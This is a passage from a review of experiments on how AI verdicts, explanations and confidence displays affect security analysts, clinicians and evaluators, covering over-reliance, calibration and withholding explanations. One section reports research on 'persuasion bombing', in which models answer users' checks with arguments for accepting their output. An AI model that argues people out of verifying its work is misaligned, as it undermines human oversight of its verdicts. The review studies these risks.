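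The Aware group gained its points by raising fewer false alarms. Even though the agent made this many mistakes, analysts in this group raised only 3.2 false alarms per queue, compared with 7.1 in the Control group. The agent did not help them find more attacks. In a queue with five malicious emails, the Aware group found an average of 4.06 and the Control group found 4.11.

### The reasons were in a separate file

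No group in the trial saw verdicts without reasons, so the results can't show whether the verdicts or the reasons misled people. In the abstract, Bono calls the explanations a significant driver of efficiency, but the trial measured them only in combination with the verdicts. Bono also doesn't report how many analysts opened the file containing the reasons.

Many of Microsoft's analysts may not have looked at the AI's reasons. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants played loan officers. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Some participants had a motive to avoid the explanation, because they had been told it might involve race or gender. Microsoft's analysts had no such motive, but they were offered a bonus for speed.

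The order of the emails may have contributed too. After the first five, nearly all the emails in the Aware group's queue were harmless, and analysts may have come to expect that. The Blind group saw emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates would show how much the order mattered. However, Bono publishes error rates only for the other two groups.

The order also complicates his finding that the Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email (2.8 minutes compared with 1.9). The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they fit the totals only as minutes. He takes the extra time as a sign that analysts focused on the emails that mattered. But most of the malicious emails were also the first ones the Aware group saw, when people may have been slower because the task was new.

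The paper's two sample explanations suggest another reason all-clears might be harder to resist. For a malicious email, the agent points to a fake DocuSign notification and a link to an unrelated domain. An analyst can check the link in a few seconds. For a harmless email, the agent mostly lists what it did not find, such as signs of phishing or malware, which gives the analyst much less to check. It also mentions that the sender is new and that the sender's domain has an unknown reputation, then says that neither indicates malice when everything else looks legitimate. An evidence gate could treat the unknown reputation as a missing record and require it before showing an all-clear.

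### Most of the time saved came from skipping emails

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. He calculated this for a workflow that the trial did not directly test, in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest. Microsoft's product works this way. With a perfect agent, analysts would read only 11 of the 93 emails. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the other 82 and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent is wrong as often as in the trial's queues, the gain falls to 3.1 times, with the same split.

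He also argues that analysts gain little from reviewing the emails the agent clears, because they tend to agree with its verdict anyway. For a rough check using the trial's figures, suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 200 of them malicious. An agent with the trial's error rates would flag 200 emails, 160 of them malicious, and clear the other 800, 40 of them malicious. Analysts would need about nine hours to read the flagged emails and would confirm about 141 attacks, or one every four minutes. Reading the other 800 would take another 24 hours. They would catch about 22 of the 40 missed attacks, at a little over an hour each, and raise about 106 false alarms.

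A SOC with few staff might reasonably decline that work, but 22 attacks is a lot for a bank to leave in its employees' inboxes. A third option is to have analysts read the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. If they performed like the Control group, they would catch about 33 of the 40 but raise about 266 false alarms.

Microsoft built the agent, ran the trial and employs the paper's author, and the paper recommends the way of working that the product already uses. An independent team should repeat the trial before anyone treats the productivity figures as settled. The 46% miss rate is less likely to reflect vendor bias, since it describes a weakness of the people using the product.

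### Evaluators who saw a bare recommendation

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts with and without reasons for people who judge innovation proposals. The study was run with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social projects. The 228 screeners decided which of 48 real entries to a health competition should advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a recommendation with a written rationale.

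Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 judged an entry on objective criteria, which are based on measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement and can't be checked against such facts, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.

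Following a recommendation more often is a problem only if the recommendation is wrong, so the effect on screening quality matters too. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper from the same experiment, reports that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening. Compared with bare recommendations, those with rationales were followed more often but did not improve quality. This agrees with what Marusich and colleagues found among members of the public.

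The newest version is more critical of rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions while recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning entries that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers say rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". So rationales increased deference to wrong recommendations, at least to wrong rejections, though Wright doesn't say by how much.

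*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the study, reports that screeners without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for screeners in both AI groups. If agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, the rationales cannot have raised overall compliance much. They probably mainly affected rejections.

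The benchmark also calls for some caution, because four experts decided which entries deserved to advance, and a proposal they rejected could still have succeeded. In the phishing trial, by contrast, whether an email was an attack was a matter of fact. The assessment of rationales was also harsher in the 2026 paper than in the 2025 paper, although the 228 evaluators were the same. This suggests that the assessment depends partly on how the researchers measured quality.

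The researchers link the influence of rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. That bias cannot explain the phishing trial, where analysts deferred to the reassuring verdict. But "reject" and "not malicious" both let the reviewer close the case, and people may be less inclined to question a verdict that ends their work. This is only a guess from two quite different experiments. If it is right, it strengthens the case for Tsegai and colleagues' rule that closing an alert requires better evidence than escalating it.

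### Physicians and lay people

Doctors looking at skin conditions reacted differently. In two experiments published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI gave a prediction with a confidence level, either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

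According to DHInsights (2026), explanations did not significantly improve the physicians' accuracy, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. That closer match can be valuable even if the number of correct diagnoses stays the same. Suppose two physicians each diagnose 70 of 100 images correctly. The first is 70% sure of every diagnosis. The second is 90% sure of 60 diagnoses, of which 54 are right, and 40% sure of the other 40, of which 16 are right. If the second physician refers those 40 patients to a specialist, the specialist will see 24 of the 30 mistakes, whereas the first physician, being equally sure of every diagnosis, has no way to choose whom to refer.

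Analysts could benefit in the same way by escalating alerts that seem doubtful. A study that counts only right and wrong verdicts, as the phishing trial did, would miss this benefit.

Lay people were easier to sway. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, reports that a persuasive explanation made them more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. The department says the effect "fades sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so differences between the experiments may explain part of the contrast.

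### Questioning the model can bring more persuasion

In all these studies, the explanation was a fixed text. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's verdict can ask for a justification, but this may not be a reliable safeguard. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also describes research on "persuasion bombing", which found that when professionals tried to check a model's output, the model could respond with objections and arguments for accepting its answer. The institute's short description gives no figures, so it shows only that this can happen.

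An analyst might ask about the flagged server, "Are you sure this is dangerous?" The model could generate two more paragraphs on how attackers use the flaw, then a list of famous break-ins in response to a further question. The file would still contain no runtime data. The analyst would have more reasons to believe the verdict without any new evidence for it, and might remember the exchange as a careful check. A question that requires a new record, such as "Which process loaded the library?", is harder to answer with rhetoric if the tool must show the record.

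### What practitioners want and fear

People who work in SOCs also worry about over-reliance. Thurner and colleagues asked 25 of them to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC, and almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating. Most blamed human factors more than the technology. They mentioned tiredness, time pressure, growing familiarity with a tool, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One analyst feared that a generation of SOC workers would be unable to work without these tools, and compared this to the lost skill of reading a paper map.

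Many interviewees also wanted reasons and sources to protect against blind trust, although others doubted that these would help. The evaluator study supports the doubters, at least where the reasons concern judgement. A reason that points to a specific record may work better, but the interviews did not measure this. Interviewees also described more safeguards than they used. For example, nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for invented claims, but only one reported using it.

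*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the researchers, both PhD students, spent six months on a multinational company's security team, observing analysts and building language-model tools with them. The researchers report that the analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. Before relying on a result, the analysts considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar answers, and whether checking it took more time than it saved.

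One of the tools wrote reports on the causes of security incidents. Its model was instructed to use concrete details from the incident, list gaps in the data, and write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing a missing value. These instructions resemble the bounded prompt in the audit by Zhu and colleagues, which reduced overreach much more in some models than in others. Hahn and colleagues did not measure how often their model followed these instructions. They also helped build the tools, which may have made the analysts' feedback more polite.

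A new recruit described starting investigations with the report tool to find an approach and understand what caused the alert. The recruit clearly found this useful, and it might be a good way to learn. But someone who reads the tool's account of the cause before looking at the logs has no independent opinion to compare it with. The researchers did not test whether investigations that started this way reached better conclusions.

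Other studies that these two papers cite give some evidence of how analysts actually behave. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one SOC put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding things such as commands and scripts, and seldom asked for high-stakes decisions. Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool in their workplace, and that it did not improve their accuracy. A tool's reasons may therefore also fail because analysts ignore them.

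Work from 2021 on intelligence analysts, before chatbots became common, had a different emphasis. It came from the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British centre that the security and intelligence agencies partly fund. Baber and colleagues' first guideline was that explanations should include relevant causes. Baber also argued that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision as well as how the system reached it.

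CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021) recommends letting people ask "what if" questions. If an AI refused someone's loan application, they could ask what would happen if their outgoings were lower, and use the answer to evaluate the model. This still seems like good advice, and a better way to question a tool than asking whether it is sure. An analyst could change the sender's domain in a suspicious email and see whether the verdict changes. The tool would have to rerun the case, though, because a language model asked to predict the result without rerunning it could make up a plausible answer.

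### Does expertise protect against over-reliance?

The interviewees described analysts with little knowledge of the field as more trusting than senior ones, and some said that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes. Thurner and colleagues point out that this conflicts with another common view, that language models are most useful for junior staff. If both views are right, the people who gain most from the tools are also the least able to catch their errors.

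The experimental results are less consistent. Physicians resisted persuasive explanations much better than lay people, but professional security analysts still missed nearly half of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. In the evaluator study, rationales had similar effects on 72 experts and 156 community volunteers. The 72 counted as experts only because they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, reviewers or financial sponsors, although press accounts call all 228 participants experienced. A sponsor may know no more than a volunteer about judging a health project, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of real expertise.

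Years of experience may also be a poor measure of the relevant skill. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors. Bono attributes this to junior staff spending more of their time on reported emails. If that is right, a senior analyst who seldom handles phishing may be more likely to accept a false all-clear than a junior who sees it every day. He does not report how often analysts at each experience level accepted the false all-clears, so the trial does not show whether this is true.

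Expert knowledge should help most when an explanation shows what the tool failed to consider. The manager whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups could dismiss the alert after learning that it was based on large encrypted transfers at night. A verdict alone would not have revealed that weakness. This is the best argument for giving experts reasons, and it also suggests why those reasons should name specific facts. The manager would have found it much harder to reject a vague reason such as "The transfer matches known patterns of data theft."

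But people can fail to see this benefit. In a second experiment, Chan showed participants a loan that an AI had rated as high risk, possibly because of the borrower's two-year employment gap. He asked how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether the gap was the reason. He then told them that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was behind the rating, participants would know not to trust the rating. But they offered 25.6% less than before, and their offers rose only when Chan guided them through the logic. Analysts may similarly fail to open an explanation just when they have information that the tool lacks.

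Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with different combinations of reasoning, citations and confidence levels. Microsoft's design could be adapted for this by adding a group that sees verdicts without reasons and recording who opens the explanations. Each analyst would also need to see more than one false all-clear, although a queue with many errors could teach them to distrust the tool.

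## How does displayed uncertainty change decisions?

An analyst who reads "not malicious, 60% confident" has more reason to look again than one who reads only "not malicious". Developers add confidence bars, percentages and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", hoping that people will accept fewer wrong verdicts. But a single number can stand for different kinds of doubt, and it gives the analyst no guidance on what to do about them.

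### Probability, amount of evidence and disagreement

A display may show the probability that a verdict is right, the amount of evidence behind it, or disagreement within that evidence. The table uses invented probabilities to show how these can diverge in four possible files on the flagged server.

| Records in the file | Chance that an attacker could exploit the server | Amount of evidence | Disagreement |
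|---|---|---|---|
| Version number only | 30% | Small | None |
| Version number, call graph, and runtime data showing that the web service loads the library | 90% | Large | None |
| The same records, plus a supplier's statement that the product is not affected | 30% | Large | Serious |
| Version number, and a month of runtime data in which nothing loads the library | 3% | Large | Slight |

The first and third files give the same probability, but the analyst should respond to them differently. When the file has only a version number, the analyst should switch on a runtime sensor. When the file has contradictory evidence, a sensor would add little, and the analyst should find out whether the supplier's statement covers the installed version. Displaying "30%" or a label such as "low confidence" hides this difference.

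Intelligence agencies have had the same problem with human analysts. National Intelligence University, a US government college, reports that several major intelligence estimates stated a level of confidence without explaining it, including the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Under *ICD 203*, a standards directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), American analysts should now give the causes of their uncertainty, such as the amount and age of the information and any gaps in it. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. For the flagged server, a runtime record would be such an indicator.

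### What calibration measures

A tool is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. Suppose two tools each give 1,000 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Number of verdicts | Right, Tool A | Right, Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 300 | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 500 | 90% | 75% |

Tool A is calibrated and Tool B is overconfident. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the distance between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the share of verdicts at each level:

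error = Σ (n / N) × |stated confidence − observed accuracy|

Here n is the number of verdicts at a level and N is the total. The error is 0 for Tool A and 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 14 percentage points for Tool B.

Calibration describes groups of verdicts. Tool A is still wrong 205 times, and 50 of those errors are among the 500 verdicts it gave with 90% confidence. All 500 have the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish the 50 wrong verdicts from the 450 correct ones. A tool can even be perfectly calibrated while giving every verdict the same score, like the physician who was 70% sure of every diagnosis.

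Discrimination is the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUC (or AUROC), the same ranking score that Stradiotti and colleagues used for explanations, on which guessing gives 0.5. Tool A is perfectly calibrated but reaches only about 0.69.

Language models do a little better on factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published results cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that withholds doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% must discard more than half of its valid answers. If it produced 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, users would see fewer than 375 right answers and about 20 wrong ones.

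### When 9% is enough to investigate

Even a good probability is useful only if the analyst knows how high it must be to justify action. Suppose a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, and let p be the probability that an alert is malicious. Closing the alert then costs 10p on average, and investigating it costs 1 − p, because the effort is needless only if the alert is harmless. The analyst should investigate when

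10p > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/11, or about 9%

An alert with a 15% chance of being malicious is well above this cut-off, since the expected loss is 1.5 from closing it and 0.85 from investigating it. But a tool might reasonably label the alert "malicious: low confidence", and an analyst with a long queue might close it for that reason. The tool could instead report "not malicious: 85% confidence", which sounds reassuring even though the probability is the same and the analyst should still investigate. At this ratio of losses, closing an alert is the better choice only when the probability that it is not malicious is above 91%.

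In Microsoft's phishing trial, 95% of the agent's all-clears were right, so a cleared email had a 5% chance of being malicious. Reviewing cleared emails is worthwhile only if missing a malicious one does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless review. When each review delays another alert, needless reviews do more harm, so an email should need a higher chance of being malicious to justify a review.

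Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts this cut-off. They trained two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, and compared three interfaces. The first showed only the verdict, the second showed the raw confidence score, and the third showed a calibrated score with an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on costs.

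Nobody used these interfaces. Chowdhury and Tanvir replaced the analyst with a fixed cut-off, which was 0.5 for the first interface, 0.7 for the second and 1/11 for the third. The 0.7 reflects their assumption that analysts who see a raw score escalate only when it is high.

| Classifier | Simulated interface | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
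| Logistic regression | Verdict only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, with recommendation | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, with recommendation | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

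The results show that a lower cut-off misses fewer attacks, which is nearly inevitable, but not that any display changes what people do. Chowdhury and Tanvir write that exposing raw confidence makes triage worse with both classifiers, but the total cost fell slightly with the random forest.

The size of the improvement is also misleading. If the original scores had been well calibrated, a cut-off of 0.5 would have produced the fewest total errors, but the lower cut-off reduced them from 36,652 to 22,682 with logistic regression. The original scores must therefore have been badly calibrated, and some of the improvement probably came from correcting them. The paper does not test the 1/11 cut-off on the raw scores, which would separate the effect of the cut-off from the effect of the correction.

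An alert gets the label "high uncertainty" if its probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, and a safety rule then escalates it. The rule never changes a decision, because every alert above 0.09 is already escalated. An alert at 0.09, where the choice between closing and escalating is closest, gets the label "low uncertainty", which an analyst could easily read as a sign that the alert is safe to close.

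The paper also describes a planned study in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts with all three interfaces. Chowdhury and Tanvir postponed the study, citing limited resources and ethics-review constraints, and report no results, although some sentences read as if recruitment had already happened.

### Words or numbers?

A tool can state a probability as a number or in words. ODNI's directive requires analysts who use words to choose from one of two sets of terms. The ranges below are those in *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), which reproduces the directive's scale:

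| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

The scale suits political forecasts better than alerts. The 9% cut-off falls inside "very unlikely", so an analyst told that an alert is very unlikely to be malicious cannot tell whether to close it (at 6%) or investigate it (at 19%). The phrase also suggests that no action is needed, while "a 19% chance of an intruder" suggests that it is.

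Readers don't reliably attach the official numerical ranges to probability words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed an earlier experiment because they thought its measure of agreement was too harsh. Their fairer measure still supported the original conclusion that intelligence organisations' methods fail to give writers and readers a shared understanding of these words.

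Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already gave to probability words. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the US National Intelligence Council, the UK's Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

Language models express uncertainty in loosely defined phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in a trivia task relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began with "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although few writers would see much difference between the two. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, when a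 developer leaves the choice of hedges to the model, its wording strongly influences how many answers people accept.

### What readers learn from a model's prose

A model's internal probabilities are often a better guide to its reliability than its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with 301 US participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants never saw this confidence.

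| Model | Discrimination by internal confidence | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

In a second set of experiments, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. The explanations were long, short, or only the opening phrase and the answer. As expected, readers were more confident when the opening phrase expressed more certainty, but longer explanations also raised their confidence. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the opening phrase and the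 answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether matching the wording to the model's confidence would help. They reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those where the randomly chosen wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiments.

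Participants had learned which of the model's answers to doubt, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

An older experiment found the same problem with numerical scores. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker predicted 40 cases and could then switch to the AI's prediction. The AI was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%. Some workers saw the AI's confidence as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

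These workers switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not measurably improve. They usually agreed with the AI already when it was confident. When it was unsure, they were unsure too, and their own predictions were still worse than the AI's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may improve decisions more when the person knows things that the AI doesn't, but they leave this for future work. Giving some workers an extra fact about each person that the AI lacked made no significant difference, though the researchers think the advantage may have been too small. With nine workers in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

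An analyst who is unsure about the flagged server can, at least in principle, get a new runtime record, while the online workers could only fall back on their first guess.

### Hedges when people can look things up

In a September 2023 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search for answers in any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

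| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% (the same answer by coincidence) | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by a statistically significant 9 points. General hedges raised it by less, and that gain could be chance. People without the AI did best and were fastest, which is less surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

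The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the two groups that saw hedges, this allows a comparison of answers with and without one. Their published estimates can be converted into the acceptance rates used for explanations:

| Type of hedge | Right answers accepted, without → with hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with hedge | Gap, without → with hedge |
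|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 56.4% → 48.0% | 35.8 → 41.2 points |
| General | 94.8% → 83.1% | 67.2% → 52.0% | 27.6 → 31.1 points |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers, with a slightly larger drop for wrong ones. A random hedge contains no information about which answers are wrong, so this difference must have come from what people did after seeing it. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others, so the hedge prompted them to check. However, the separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, and accuracy was not significantly higher for hedged answers than for unhedged ones within either group.

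These figures give a rough estimate of when a hedge is worth adding. A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the hedge helps overall when the answer has less than a 74% chance of being right (8.4 / 11.4). For the general hedge, the limit is about 57%. A tool that was right 95% of the time and hedged at random would therefore make its users less accurate. In a SOC, where a wrong all-clear does much more harm than a needless check, the limit for hedging an all-clear would be higher. But analysts who see a hedge on nearly every all-clear may stop noticing it.

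Participants also disagreed about what a hedge meant. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found no answer, found conflicting ones or failed to understand what it found. Others suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. People who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limits more often than those who saw general ones (20.7% compared with 7.4%). These interpretations would lead an analyst to different next steps, which is a practical reason to state the cause of the doubt along with the doubt.

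### Confidence bars on a security dashboard

Only one of these experiments included security analysts. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, recruited 12 analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant saw 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations and classified each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Four alerts came with a confidence bar, four with two or three sentences of prose, four with a counterfactual (such as that the alert would have lower priority if the source address were not on a threat list), and four with a confidence bar and optional prose.

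| Shown with the recommendation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Prose | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar and optional prose | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The confidence bar did worst when shown alone and best when shown with a reason. Perhaps analysts who see only a number know to worry but not what to check. In the confidence-bar condition, 42% of participants said they glanced at the display but rarely inspected the details.

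The study can't show that any of these displays helps, because nobody triaged alerts without one. If people had scored 70% with the bare recommendation, the confidence bar would have lowered their score. Rajhans also doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so better accuracy could mean that people followed a mostly accurate AI more often. The "trust calibration" measure comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation and doesn't compare trust with the AI's accuracy. The paper calls the changed judgements "justified", but it counted any change, including those from right to wrong.

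The samples are also small. Each accuracy figure rests on 96 judgements, so the combined display's 4-point lead over the counterfactual amounts to about four judgements. The paper describes rotating the order of the displays but not the alerts shown with each, so some displays may have had easier alerts. The reported F statistic of 18.42 is also much larger than scores on four alerts per person would normally produce. A rough calculation gives about 3, unless nearly everyone got the same alerts right. Rajhans, a senior manager at the security software company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary. They are reasonable to test, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for them.

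### Better decisions or less acceptance?

Displayed uncertainty clearly changes how people feel about an answer and often whether they accept it. There is much less evidence that it improves decisions. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues, people adjusted their trust in the right direction, but their answers did not improve. Answers improved in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but those participants could search the web, and people who did their own research without the AI did slightly better still.

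Lower trust may not change behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that marked which claims in a language model's answer had support in the source papers and which did not. Participants trusted the model significantly less with this interface than with one that showed ordinary citations. But when they edited the model's text, they kept about as much of it with either interface. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of rewriting, along with limited time and a cluttered screen.

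A generic warning in a SOC will therefore most likely lead analysts to accept somewhat fewer verdicts, both right and wrong, with a modestly larger drop for wrong ones. A larger benefit would require a score that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, a cut-off that reflects how much harm a miss would do, and a record that the analyst can fetch to settle the doubt. For the flagged server, the message "30%, above the 9% level for investigation, no runtime data" would meet the last two conditions, but whether 30% deserves attention depends on how well the tool's past scores identified servers that attackers could exploit.

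## What is lost when an explanation is withheld?

A gate that hides the paragraph on the flagged server removes an unsupported claim about danger, but it also leaves the analyst with less to work from. Critics of gating can make at least seven arguments from this loss. There is direct experimental evidence on three of them: that people read silence as reassurance, that they stop following a tool that falls silent, and that a verdict without an explanation still sways them. For the other four, the evidence is indirect or missing.

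Searches of recent papers on abstaining AI turned up no trial comparing working analysts who used a gated tool with others whose tool always explained, although one may exist under another name. In the closest experiments, the AI withheld a prediction or advice from clinicians or members of the public. An analyst who sees the verdict but not the reason may react differently.

### Silence read as reassurance

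Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 US clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for every condition. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced any score that the researchers considered potentially harmful.

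The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld some right ones, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect gate. These are the results for the conditions where the gate applied:

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Treated when not needed | Untreated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
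| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. For patients who had the condition, a wrong score indicated that it was unlikely. Clinicians missed treatments about as often when the tool refused to give a score as when it gave a wrong one, so they behaved as if a refusal also meant the condition was unlikely.

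The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise in missed treatments. But if clinicians were treating less as they went on, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, and that rate hardly changed (40% and 41%).

Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Even so, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a deferral to mean no diagnosis. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, which would also apply to a queue where some alerts have a full paragraph and others have one line about missing records.

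Experience with decision-support tools may help. Clinicians who had used one before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw a stated refusal. A gated tool could instead leave the panel blank, which an analyst might take as a sign that it found nothing wrong or is still loading, or it could list the missing records, as in the Stella Ops design. A list should be the hardest to mistake for an all-clear, because "no runtime data" names something the analyst can fetch. This is a guess, since the study did not compare the three formats.

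### New and well-hidden attacks

Evidence is often scarcest when an attack is new. Suppose someone discovered a flaw yesterday, and there are no reported attacks using it, no supplier statement and no patch. The analyst has shown that the vulnerable code is reachable and running on a server, and has a signed record of where the software came from. The server scores 22 + 20 + 10 = 52 in the Stella Ops scheme, so the tool hides its advice. A server with an old flaw can get advice by default even without runtime data.

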